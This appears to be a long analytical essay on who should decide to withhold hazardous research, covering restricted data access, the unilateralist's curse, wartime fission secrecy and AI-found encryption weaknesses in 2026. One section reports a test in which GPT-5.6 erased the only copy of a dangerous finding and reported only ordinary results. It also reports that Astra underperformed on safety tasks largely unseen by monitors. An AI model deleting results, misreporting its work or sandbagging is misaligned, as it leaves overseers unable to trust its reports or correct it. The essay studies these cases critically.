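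Reviewers may also be too strict. The US National Institutes of Health has committees that decide who can use sensitive human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months to decide, and that scientists have complained that decisions are arbitrary or obscure and that committees single out unpopular lines of research for refusal. Appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore call for deadlines, appeals and a neutral body to enforce the rules.

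IBBIS falls somewhat short of that last standard. Its technical lead is an author of the study whose data it guards, and Microsoft, which led the study, pays for the data's safekeeping. A scientist who suspects that the fix works less well than the paper claims, and wants to check the original data, has to apply to an organisation with a stake in the answer. Nothing suggests that IBBIS has abused this position, and an expert committee reviews the requests, but the arrangement is meant to be permanent and so should not depend on goodwill.

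There seem to be no public figures on how many people have applied to IBBIS, how many it has refused or how long it takes to decide. IBBIS could publish those numbers without revealing anything hazardous. The scheme was still in use in July 2026, when the same team placed the data from a second study there. MLCommons reports one use of its own arrangement so far, in which a member organisation reviewed the code for the jailbreaks.

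### Leaks

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose each approved researcher has a hypothetical 1% chance of losing control of the material. With 50 researchers, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. In the earlier example, sharing the pathogen result privately was better than silence only if the leak risk stayed below about 2%, and two such researchers would reach that limit.

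A higher risk of a leak is acceptable for the Paraphrase data because the companies had updated their software before anyone outside the project could ask for the data. A leak before the fix could have helped people order dangerous DNA, but now it would mostly help them test companies that have not updated, or give them a head start in looking for new weaknesses. Tiered access is therefore safest as the last stage of coordinated disclosure, and is a much weaker safeguard when nobody can fix the hazard.

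A confidentiality agreement lets the gatekeeper punish a leak but not undo it. Bloomfield and colleagues propose several technical precautions, including hidden marks in each copy of a dataset that could show whose copy leaked, and false records that could raise an alarm when someone opens them. However, the marks may not survive editing, and a false record might end up in legitimate research. Keeping the data in a secure environment is stronger protection because approved users never receive their own copy.

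Managed access also makes it possible to oversee how people use AI design tools, which is partly why *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends tiered access to them.

Controlling data has another limit. Chan and colleagues conclude that removing hazardous material from a model's training data does not reliably remove the capability. Bloomfield and colleagues answer that this makes it more important to control the data itself, so that nobody can use it to restore what a developer removed. This is a fair reply for future measurements, but it does not help with data that are already public, which their proposal does not restrict.

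### Cost and slower replication

The endowment pays for an outside body to review requests indefinitely, which few university laboratories could afford. If a scheme ended with a three-year grant, someone else would have to take charge of the sensitive files. Secure environments are even more expensive because they would need enough computing power for researchers to train AI models inside them. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared system, with user fees covering part of the running costs. Without public money, the rules would favour large companies and rich universities.

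Delay may be the greater drawback. The design tools in the Paraphrase Project were already two years old when the paper appeared. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, a co-author, wants someone to repeat the study every six months, which would be impossible if each round needed another year and a half of negotiation. Wittmann replies that the team spent that time inventing a procedure that others can now copy, and Alexanian says that IBBIS is already discussing similar arrangements with other groups. Neither claim has been tested much, since the second study came from largely the same people.

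*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) shows what access to the data makes possible. It used a selection of the original designs to give the four updated screening tools a harder test. Two tools did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. Wittmann and colleagues concluded that the fix holds up against widely used design tools but could fail against much better ones. That conclusion is more useful than the original 97% to a company choosing screening software, but the team includes the people who make and sell the software. An outside group could apply to IBBIS for the same data and run its own test.

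## Who decides what is withheld

IBBIS can refuse an applicant because it controls access to the redesigned toxin sequences, but most hazardous findings have no such gatekeeper. Several groups may reach the same result within a few months, and any of them can publish it without asking the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that independent decisions of this kind lead to too much publication even when everyone wants only the common good.

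### The unilateralist's curse

The term "unilateralist's curse" adapts the "winner's curse" from auction theory. When many people bid for something of uncertain value, the winner is usually somebody who overestimated its value. Similarly, the group that publishes a dangerous result is usually the one that most underestimated the danger. Even if the groups' average judgement is sound, the most optimistic group decides for all of them.

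Suppose a result is harmful, and each of *N* groups independently has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 10%, the chance is 41% for five groups and 88% for twenty, even though each group is just as careful in both cases.

If the five groups decide by majority vote, the research result is published only if at least three of them are wrong. The chance of that is about 1%.

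Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken group can suppress useful work. In the table, each group is also assumed to have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a useful result too dangerous.

| Rule for five groups | Harmful result comes out | Useful result stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three must approve | about 1% | about 1% |
| Four must approve | 0.05% | 8% |
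| Any one can veto | 0.001% | 41% |

The best rule depends on how bad each mistake is. If both are equally bad, a simple majority works best. But suppose harmful and useful results are equally common, and publishing a harmful one is a hundred times as bad as withholding a useful one. Requiring four approvals then gives the lowest expected loss of the four rules.

These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently, but groups that read the same papers and compete for the same prizes will often make the same mistake. If all five always judge alike, a harmful result is published 10% of the time under every rule in the table, so voting gives no protection. If they share one judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise, a harmful result is published about 25% of the time when anyone can publish and about 5% of the time under a majority vote. Adding more voters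 from the same field therefore helps less than adding a few who are likely to make different mistakes.

The curse is also weaker for results that are obviously terrible. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each group's estimate of a result's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each group has about a 16% chance of thinking the result beneficial, and with four groups the chance that at least one acts is about half. If the true value is only slightly negative, at least one of the four nearly always acts. The curse therefore matters most for results whose danger is hard to judge, as is the case in much dangerous-capability research.

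### Ways to counter it

Groups can share their data and reasoning before deciding what to withhold, but if a finding is hazardous, they may disagree about whether to share it at all. Even people who have seen all the evidence still disagree, as the advisers on the H5N1 papers did.

A group can also discount its own judgement without talking to anyone, by asking whether it would still publish if it knew that everyone else with the result had decided against it. In one version of the model, a group with one counterpart should act only if its estimate of the benefit is above 0.54 standard deviations. With three counterparts, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a later forum post, looks at groups that learn from one another's behaviour, for example by treating others' silence as evidence. Both approaches require some idea of how many others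 have the result, which a laboratory often doesn't know.

The remaining option is to defer to a law, an institution or a vote, whatever one privately believes. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". In their best example, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

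Holding a vote requires deciding who can take part. Limiting the vote to those able to act can bias the result, because people who thought the work was dangerous may never have acquired the ability. A vote among the companies that build the most capable AI models would have this bias. Including everyone the result could affect is rarely practical and may require telling them the secret.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that progress has often depended on people who ignored the majority, and Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. But they add that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that scientists today are probably less inclined to defer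 to authority than in the past.

Ellsberg's case also shows why a vote among insiders is not always a good test. His colleagues worked for the government that the documents embarrassed. A review panel of an AI company's staff would have a similar conflict of interest over a finding that could delay a product.

### Nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940

Physicists faced this problem just before the Second World War. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, had worked out in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and filed a secret patent to keep the idea from spreading. After German chemists split uranium, the urgent question was whether each split released enough neutrons to cause more. On 2 February 1939, before anyone knew the answer, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, France's leading nuclear physicist. In a memoir printed in *The Intellectual Migration*,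 Szilard recalled proposing that British, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if a chain reaction turned out to be possible.

By March, teams in New York and Paris had found that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to keep the American results quiet. Enrico Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to go along with the majority. But their vote could not bind the Paris team, and within a day or two they learned that it had published.

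Szilard's group then sought a wider voluntary agreement, with help from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, records that leading American and British physicists agreed but Joliot-Curie refused, apparently because a letter had gone to the journal *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, self-censorship then largely collapsed, and all but a few physicists published freely for about another year.

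In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in all American scientific journals, mainly because of uranium research. Under the resulting voluntary arrangement, editors sent doubtful papers to a "Reference Committee". The historian Spencer Weart notes that the physicists' self-censorship took more than a year after the first attempt to become fairly complete. According to a magazine article that karvind summarises in *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, *Physical Review* withheld the discovery of plutonium until several months after the bombing of Nagasaki.

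The second attempt relied on a limited number of editors instead of every laboratory that could do the experiment, and it had the further advantage of being made in wartime. But it came too late for the papers published in 1939, and it did not bind journals abroad.

Even a successful agreement in 1939 might have gained little time. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, working in Poland, had independently noticed that fission released extra neutrons, and at first decided to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and Bostrom and colleagues say this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed.

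The later silence also revealed information, because Soviet physicists noticed that prominent names had disappeared from American journals and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

### Authors, companies and conferences

Several people or bodies could decide what AI research to withhold, and they see a result at different stages. The researchers who produce it see it first and understand it best, but they have the most to gain from publishing. They may be more willing to accept a check than critics of the field assume. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages. Fifty-nine per cent supported pre-publication review for work with "some chance of adverse impact".

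Most of them also favoured openness, but more for some parts of a result than for others. Eighty-four per cent thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. The survey is now seven years old, and only 524 of the 3,030 researchers invited (17%) took part. People interested in governance may have been more likely to answer. Researchers who support review in principle may also be less willing to accept a particular reviewer's refusal.

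The researchers rated, on a scale from 0 to 3, how much they trusted various bodies to shape advanced AI in the public interest. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2. Respondents working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56. Zhang and colleagues observe that the bodies researchers trust most have a fairly small role in developing and managing AI.

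The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, was one of the better-trusted bodies, with a score of 1.89. In 2021 it recommended that research leaders consider possible harms earlier in a project and commend researchers who point them out. It also recommended that conferences review the riskiest papers separately. The recommendations were voluntary, and the Partnership had no power to stop a paper.

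Conferences have more influence because researchers' careers depend on them. NeurIPS, one of the two conferences in the survey, began asking authors in 2020 to discuss the broader impact of their work, and sent some papers to ethics reviewers. Ethics reviewers usually see a paper after it is finished, when the authors may already have posted it online. Rejecting a posted paper punishes the authors without withdrawing the result. Authors can also submit a rejected paper elsewhere, so the most permissive conference decides whether it is published. Editors can negotiate more easily when the authors have not released the hazardous material, as was the case when *Science* negotiated over the redesigned toxins.

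A company can act much earlier than a conference, since it employs the researchers and holds the model. It can stop a project, delay a paper or restrict access while it repairs a flaw. But it can give the same reasons for withholding an embarrassing finding as for withholding a dangerous one, and outsiders will struggle to tell the two apart. It may also have a contractual right to redact what outside evaluators write about its models.

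### The state

A government can overrule others within its borders who decide what to withhold, and the US government began to use that influence over AI models in 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. In June the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) says OpenAI told the government who was taking part. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, and *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) called it the first frontier model to clear a US government access process.

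Both requests concerned access to models rather than publication of findings, but they raise the same question of accountability. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models and chose not to make it public. There may be good reasons to keep test questions secret, but if the criteria are secret too, nobody outside can check whether officials apply them consistently or for the stated purpose.

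Governments can also suppress useful work for reasons unrelated to its hazards. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an exercise in which participants found 139 new ways around AI systems' safeguards and concluded that some categories in the government's risk framework were too vague to use. The completed report never came out. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. This resembles the veto problem in the table, but the reported motive was political rather than a mistaken view of the danger.

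Government control does not remove the unilateralist's curse either. Even if every laboratory obeys its own government, the government that judges a result most favourably can still allow its publication. Governments that tried to control cryptography had the same problem, because mathematicians abroad could publish.

### A proposed committee procedure

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a detailed alternative in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, published in July 2026. The procedure lets researchers withhold material, but requires them to justify each restriction to a committee and disclose that the restriction exists. It starts with four levels of disclosure.

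| Level | What happens to the material |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Researchers publish code, data where the law allows, the evaluation procedure, overall results and a summary of uncertainties |
| L1: public with redactions | They remove prompts, weights or attack details that would add to a reader's capabilities, and record why |
| L2: controlled access | They share sensitive material with vetted outsiders who repeat or attack the work |
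| L3: delayed release | They disclose now that the material exists and why they are withholding it, and release it once the risk falls or safeguards exist |

Each restriction goes to a committee of at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer not involved in the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If the subject knowledge is proprietary, the organisation's own safety team can replace the outside expert. The committee still needs a named external reviewer if the study claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. Claims that will be used to justify releasing a model or making policy need a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve medical research on people.

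**Justification.** The committee signs a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how plausible the misuse is, and how much harm it would do
3. whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk
4. which disclosure level applies
5. a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to withhold.

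A public log entry lists the disclosure level, the kinds of material withheld, the re-evaluation date and the names of the committee members who signed.

Anyone can appeal a restriction on the grounds that it is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the restriction is still in force after its review date. A new committee then hears the appeal, and at least half its members must have had no part in the first decision.

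This would clearly improve on a company's unexplained statement that something was too dangerous to publish. The review date matters most, because restrictions tend to stay in place after the reasons for them are gone if nobody has to renew them. A log would also let outsiders see how many papers a laboratory restricts each year.

But the procedure is untested. Navaie applied a related scoring system, which rates how well papers document their safety claims, to eight published papers. A second person scored three of them and agreed on 83% of the ratings. This is modest evidence that different people can use the scoring system consistently, but the exercise did not test whether a committee would make good decisions about hazardous material. Navaie calls for a trial with a conference, funder or laboratory.

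The largest gap in Navaie's procedure concerns the unilateralist's curse, which comes from groups that wrongly think a result is safe. These groups never propose a restriction, and a committee meets only when somebody proposes one. The procedure therefore guards against excessive secrecy much better than against careless publication. To address both, a conference or funder would have to require at least a brief hazard check for every project in certain fields.

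The level of scrutiny also depends on how much people will rely on a study's claims, not on how dangerous its material is. An exploratory project could produce a very hazardous by-product and still qualify for the lightest committee review. In a company, everyone on that committee might be an employee, since the safety reviewer must be independent of the study but not of the employer.

Navaie specifies no voting rule. Suppose that each of three members independently has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a justified restriction. If one objection is enough to block it, the committee rejects the restriction 27% of the time, compared with about 3% under a majority vote. Navaie also sets no deadline, so an author could wait months for a decision, as applicants for restricted genetic data sometimes do.

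The log itself could be hazardous. In 1939, an entry describing withheld material on uranium would have shown other countries where to look, much as the missing names did. Describing material only by broad category reduces that risk but gives critics less to appeal against. Naming the members makes them accountable but also identifies them as people who know the secret. For a few findings, the existence of a restriction may have to stay confidential too, and none of the four levels allows for that.

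Navaie acknowledges that laboratories might fill in the forms without much thought, and suggests random audits to catch this. A company that accepts the extra work alone could also fall behind its competitors, so Navaie would have conferences, funders and regulators require the procedure and provide money to help small groups comply. They would also need to find enough reviewers. In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim.

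### When an AI agent makes the decision

All these procedures depend on a person knowing about the finding. AI agents now do research themselves, so a model may be the first to judge whether a result is dangerous. *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested what four models would do in that situation.

The researchers told each model that it was an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery no human could make in a lifetime. In the scenario, the agent had to report its progress to an organisation and could send no other message, and such reports often leaked to the military. Each prompt contained one main finding and two or three others from the same field, which was mathematics, biology or physics. The researchers tried eight main findings in each field, five of them dual-use. The prompts described the findings without saying that they were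 dangerous. One mathematical finding was a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption.

When told that its reports leaked to the military, GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of them. In 57% of episodes it deleted the result and did not report it. Kezin and colleagues describe one episode in which it erased the only copy of the factoring proof and then reported only the ordinary results. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted the finding, and always reported it when they did.

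The discoveries were fictional, and several features of the scenario favoured silence. The claim that no human could make the discovery meant that others were very unlikely to get it if the agent kept silent, and the warning about leaks made reporting it seem close to publishing it. The agent also had no safer way to report it. The figures therefore show how GPT-5.6 behaved under those instructions, and an agent in an ordinary laboratory might behave differently. A model may also act differently if it suspects that a scenario is a test. The comparison between models is more informative, because all four faced the same kind of scenario and only one regularly hid what it had done.

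There is some evidence of quiet withholding in real work. In *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, Kovacs (2026) reports that Astra underperformed on some safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

Leaving a dangerous finding out of a report that is likely to leak can be defensible. Szilard wanted physicists to do something similar, but he kept the knowledge, discussed it with colleagues and could later take it to a government. Rotblat could also reconsider when war broke out. An agent that deletes the only copy of a finding removes the option to reconsider. Withholding a finding is normally easier to reverse than publishing it, but deleting it may be as permanent as publication.

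Silent deletion also hides the decision itself. The organisation receives a report that reads as if the project found nothing dangerous, so nobody knows to convene a committee, consult an expert or appeal. Defenders lose their warning as well. If one model can find a fast factoring method, another may find it later, and banks and governments would have had no reason to replace their encryption in the meantime.

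Correlated errors are a practical concern when many agents are copies of one model, because their judgments are not independent. If the model is disposed to hide a certain kind of result, most copies may hide it, and rerunning the project may not reveal it. Using different models is a better check, since Kezin and colleagues found large differences between them.

Developers could remove much of the problem by giving an agent a secure way to tell a few named people about a hazardous finding, permission to leave the details out of its ordinary reports, and storage it cannot erase, where those people can examine the result. The secure channel has to come first, because an agent that can report only through a channel it expects to leak must either expose the finding or hide it from the people responsible for its work.

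## The weaknesses in encryption found by AI in 2026

The factoring proof that GPT-5.6 erased was fictional, but AI systems found real weaknesses in encryption in 2026. Anthropic published two sets of findings that summer and autumn, and both Anthropic and OpenAI kept others secret. By December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had reportedly asked AI companies to stop looking for more weaknesses.

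### Why nobody can patch a mathematical weakness

Most secure connections on the internet start with a mathematical problem that is easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two prime numbers in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to recover them from the result if they are large enough. RSA encryption relies on that problem, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different one. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, but cryptographers trust them because capable people have attacked them for decades without success.

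wolfSSL's maintainers could repair their certificate flaw by correcting their own code. A faster way to solve the underlying problem weakens every product that relies on it, however well its programmers did their work. Longer keys sometimes restore the safety margin. If they don't, everyone has to move to a system based on a different problem, and a browser can't do that until the websites it connects to have done it too.

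Upgrading encryption protects only new messages, not copies made before the upgrade. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) summarises a White House warning that foreign actors may already be storing encrypted data to read later.

The replacements already exist. Governments had begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers, before AI found these weaknesses. In June 2026 the White House ordered federal agencies to move faster, and its budget office explained how in Vought's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

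### HAWK, the lattice papers and the withheld findings

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic described an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the scheme's key strength. Each extra bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would mean an attack took about 18 billion billion times less work. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no systems needed replacing.

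The second set of findings concerned lattices. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) describes a lattice as a regular grid of points, like those on graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions. Some cryptographic systems, including two US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the systems more efficient but may give an attacker something to exploit.

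Anthropic's main result was a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. In a simplified comparison, an old attack might take 2^*n* steps, where *n* is the size of the system, and a new one 2 to the power of (log₂ *n*)². If *n* is 256, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one 2^64. Doubling *n* to 512 raises the old attack to 2^512 steps but the new one only to 2^81. Enlarging the system therefore adds much less protection than its users expected.

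The real attack has enormous overheads. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of the two standards. No computer could perform that many, and earlier attacks need far fewer. The new attack's advantage also appears as *n* grows, but the standards keep *n* at 256 and add components to reach higher security levels. The group still expected someone to improve the attack soon.

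Anthropic showed drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers on 30 November. The review group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, released its assessment the same day. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes a weekend of speculation that an AI company had broken widely used encryption. Releasing the assessment with the papers was useful because readers who had heard the rumour could see both the attack and an outside estimate of the resources it would require. Anthropic also reported results that strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower but may be harder to attack.

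The third set concerned encryption that people already use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported them to the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect the post-quantum standards and had nothing to do with the lattice papers. They did not disclose the systems affected, the methods used or the exact dates of discovery.

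| | HAWK | Lattice papers | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | None | Organisations are adopting the affected standards | In use across the internet |
| Practical threat | Much weaker than its designers intended | None at present | Not immediate, according to the companies |
| Remedy | Withdraw the scheme | Keep migrating, with the strongest settings and alternatives ready | Replace the affected systems |
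| Time needed | One day | No emergency change | Months for the quickest companies, longer for others |
| What the public got | The attack | The attack, after two weeks of private review | The fact that weaknesses exist |

These differences justify most of the variation in how the findings were treated. Criminals had nothing to break into with the published HAWK attack and no way to run the published lattice attack. A practical attack on deployed encryption would be useful to them until migration was complete. But outsiders can't check whether the third set of findings is that serious, because the companies have released neither the findings nor an independent assessment of them.

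### What happened in early December

Most of the story became public within nine days. The companies and agencies have confirmed some of it, and the rest comes from news reports, mostly based on anonymous sources.

- **30 November.** On the day Anthropic published its lattice papers, The Information reported that OpenAI had recently paused work on potential cryptographic breakthroughs.
- **2 December.** The NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, citing undisclosed discoveries by AI companies. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, notes that the call concerned national security systems and that officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and Google and the software organisation Mozilla sped up their own moves.
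- **3 and 4 December.** The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their research at the NSA's behest. The Financial Times reported that the agency wanted any further work confined to small teams cooperating with it.
- **5 December.** Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement, which confirmed the discoveries and the secrecy but did not mention a pause.
- **6 December.** VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had been in private talks with the government since summer. Reuters then reported that the NSA was considering new rules. They would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses, and give the NSA a first look at significant findings.
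- **7 December.** The New York Times identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern.
- **8 December.** The NSA denied that it was slowing technology down. Anthropic banned its customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking encryption. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that some AI capabilities, including codebreaking, might be reserved for government institutions and national laboratories.

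Grubbs collects many of these reports in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026). Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries the Reuters account, which relies on two anonymous sources. They said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused their research at the NSA's request. Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one source said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei, more cautiously, said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Anthropic still published its lattice papers at the end of November, so if the October date is right, either the pause did not cover them or the research was already finished.

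*NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes a statement in which the NSA rejected the reports and said it was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign intelligence services. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that the agency did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The denial therefore does not settle the matter, since an agency could make such a request and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the NSA did not immediately respond to a request for further comment.

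Reuters could not establish whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

In *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, Anthropic announced limits on its customers' use of its models for cryptanalysis (the study of how to break encryption), along with filters to enforce them. Customers may not develop new or improved attacks on widely used cryptography or try to solve the mathematical problems behind it. They can still add encryption to an app or look for bugs in cryptographic code. The ban took effect immediately, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption*. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude from breaking encryption*, lists Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the models with filters. TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new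 ways to crack encryption* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said safeguards had to keep pace with AI's rapid improvement in mathematics and cryptography.

### The case for restriction

The security argument starts with the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A mathematical attack may be much easier to steal than a model, since the main idea could fit in a short document or in one employee's memory. The NSA says foreign spies are already targeting the companies' models, research and staff, though it has published no evidence that anyone has taken cryptographic findings. AI companies also manage their own security with little outside supervision.

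Pausing AI research into cryptography leaves fewer new findings to steal, but it does not protect the findings companies already have, and a spy who stole the model could resume the search elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this point in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* and adds that the effort spent on breaking encryption was always tiny compared with the effort spent on AI progress. Cryptanalysis improves as models improve, even when nobody is working on it directly. Protecting model weights is therefore at least as important as controlling the research.

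A better reason for caution is that migration takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish migrating their own systems several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Both companies are rich, have excellent engineers, and knew about the problem in advance. A hospital or a water company will probably take longer, and it benefits from every month in which attackers do not know the method.

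OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called encryption a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees which research and when. In the longer version of his statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman adds that designers of a new algorithm have to look for attacks on it, and that many of those attacks may work on older algorithms too. Even a programme to strengthen encryption could therefore produce findings that would be dangerous to publish.

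Government authority also gives the companies a common rule, so that the least cautious company does not decide for all of them. But OpenAI is one of the companies the NSA would supervise, and Altman has good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the government. The joint statement OpenAI signed the day before the podcast appeared was less accommodating, citing Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

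The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it is responsible for protecting American communications but collects intelligence by breaking other people's. If it saw every significant finding first, it could use a weakness before anyone repaired it. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) gives two reasons for distrust. The first is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 and to which government agencies would have held the keys. Matt Blaze, who later published the master-key attack, found a serious flaw in it. The second is that documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA had secretly tried to weaken encryption, including by influencing a federal standard for generating random numbers.

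The agency's conduct in 2026 looks better. It urged people to abandon the vulnerable systems, and VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies expected. The agency would have had little reason to hurry if it mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would do the same with the next finding, and the reported proposals include no deadline for warning the public.

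### Stress-testing, rediscovery and academic research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks caution about disclosure is sensible but slowing the research is not. Cryptographers gain confidence in a system by trying to break it and failing. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument fits what happened in 2026. If the companies had stopped this research in June, HAWK might still have been a candidate for a national standard, and users of post-quantum encryption would know less about which kind of lattice to trust.

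Those examples best support looking for flaws in systems that few people use yet. Finding a flaw in HAWK before deployment made everyone safer. The case for looking is slightly different for encryption that billions of people depend on, because somebody has to keep any flaw secret for years. Such a finding is still valuable, because without it the NSA would have had less reason to issue its warning.

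Restricting publication also withholds the results of failed attacks, which can help engineers choose a replacement for a broken system if they are well documented. The review group asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent. However, a list of systems that survived can draw attention to those left out. A company could avoid that problem by publishing failures only for systems that users are moving to.

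Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the restrictions would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Earlier secrets support this only in part. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, had discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography by 1974, and academics published their own versions between 1976 and 1978. But IBM researchers who knew of a powerful technique called differential cryptanalysis in 1974 kept it quiet after talking to the NSA, and academics did not publish it until about 1990. Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994.

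AI should shorten those periods. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. Estimates of China's delay vary. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. The investor Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Chinese open-weight models to make the discoveries six to nine months later, while Mowshowitz would guess closer to twelve. If the lag is 90 days and Anthropic stopped in October, Chinese models could reach the level of its October models in January 2027. A break would not necessarily follow immediately, because the models would still need people to direct them and enough computing power for the search.

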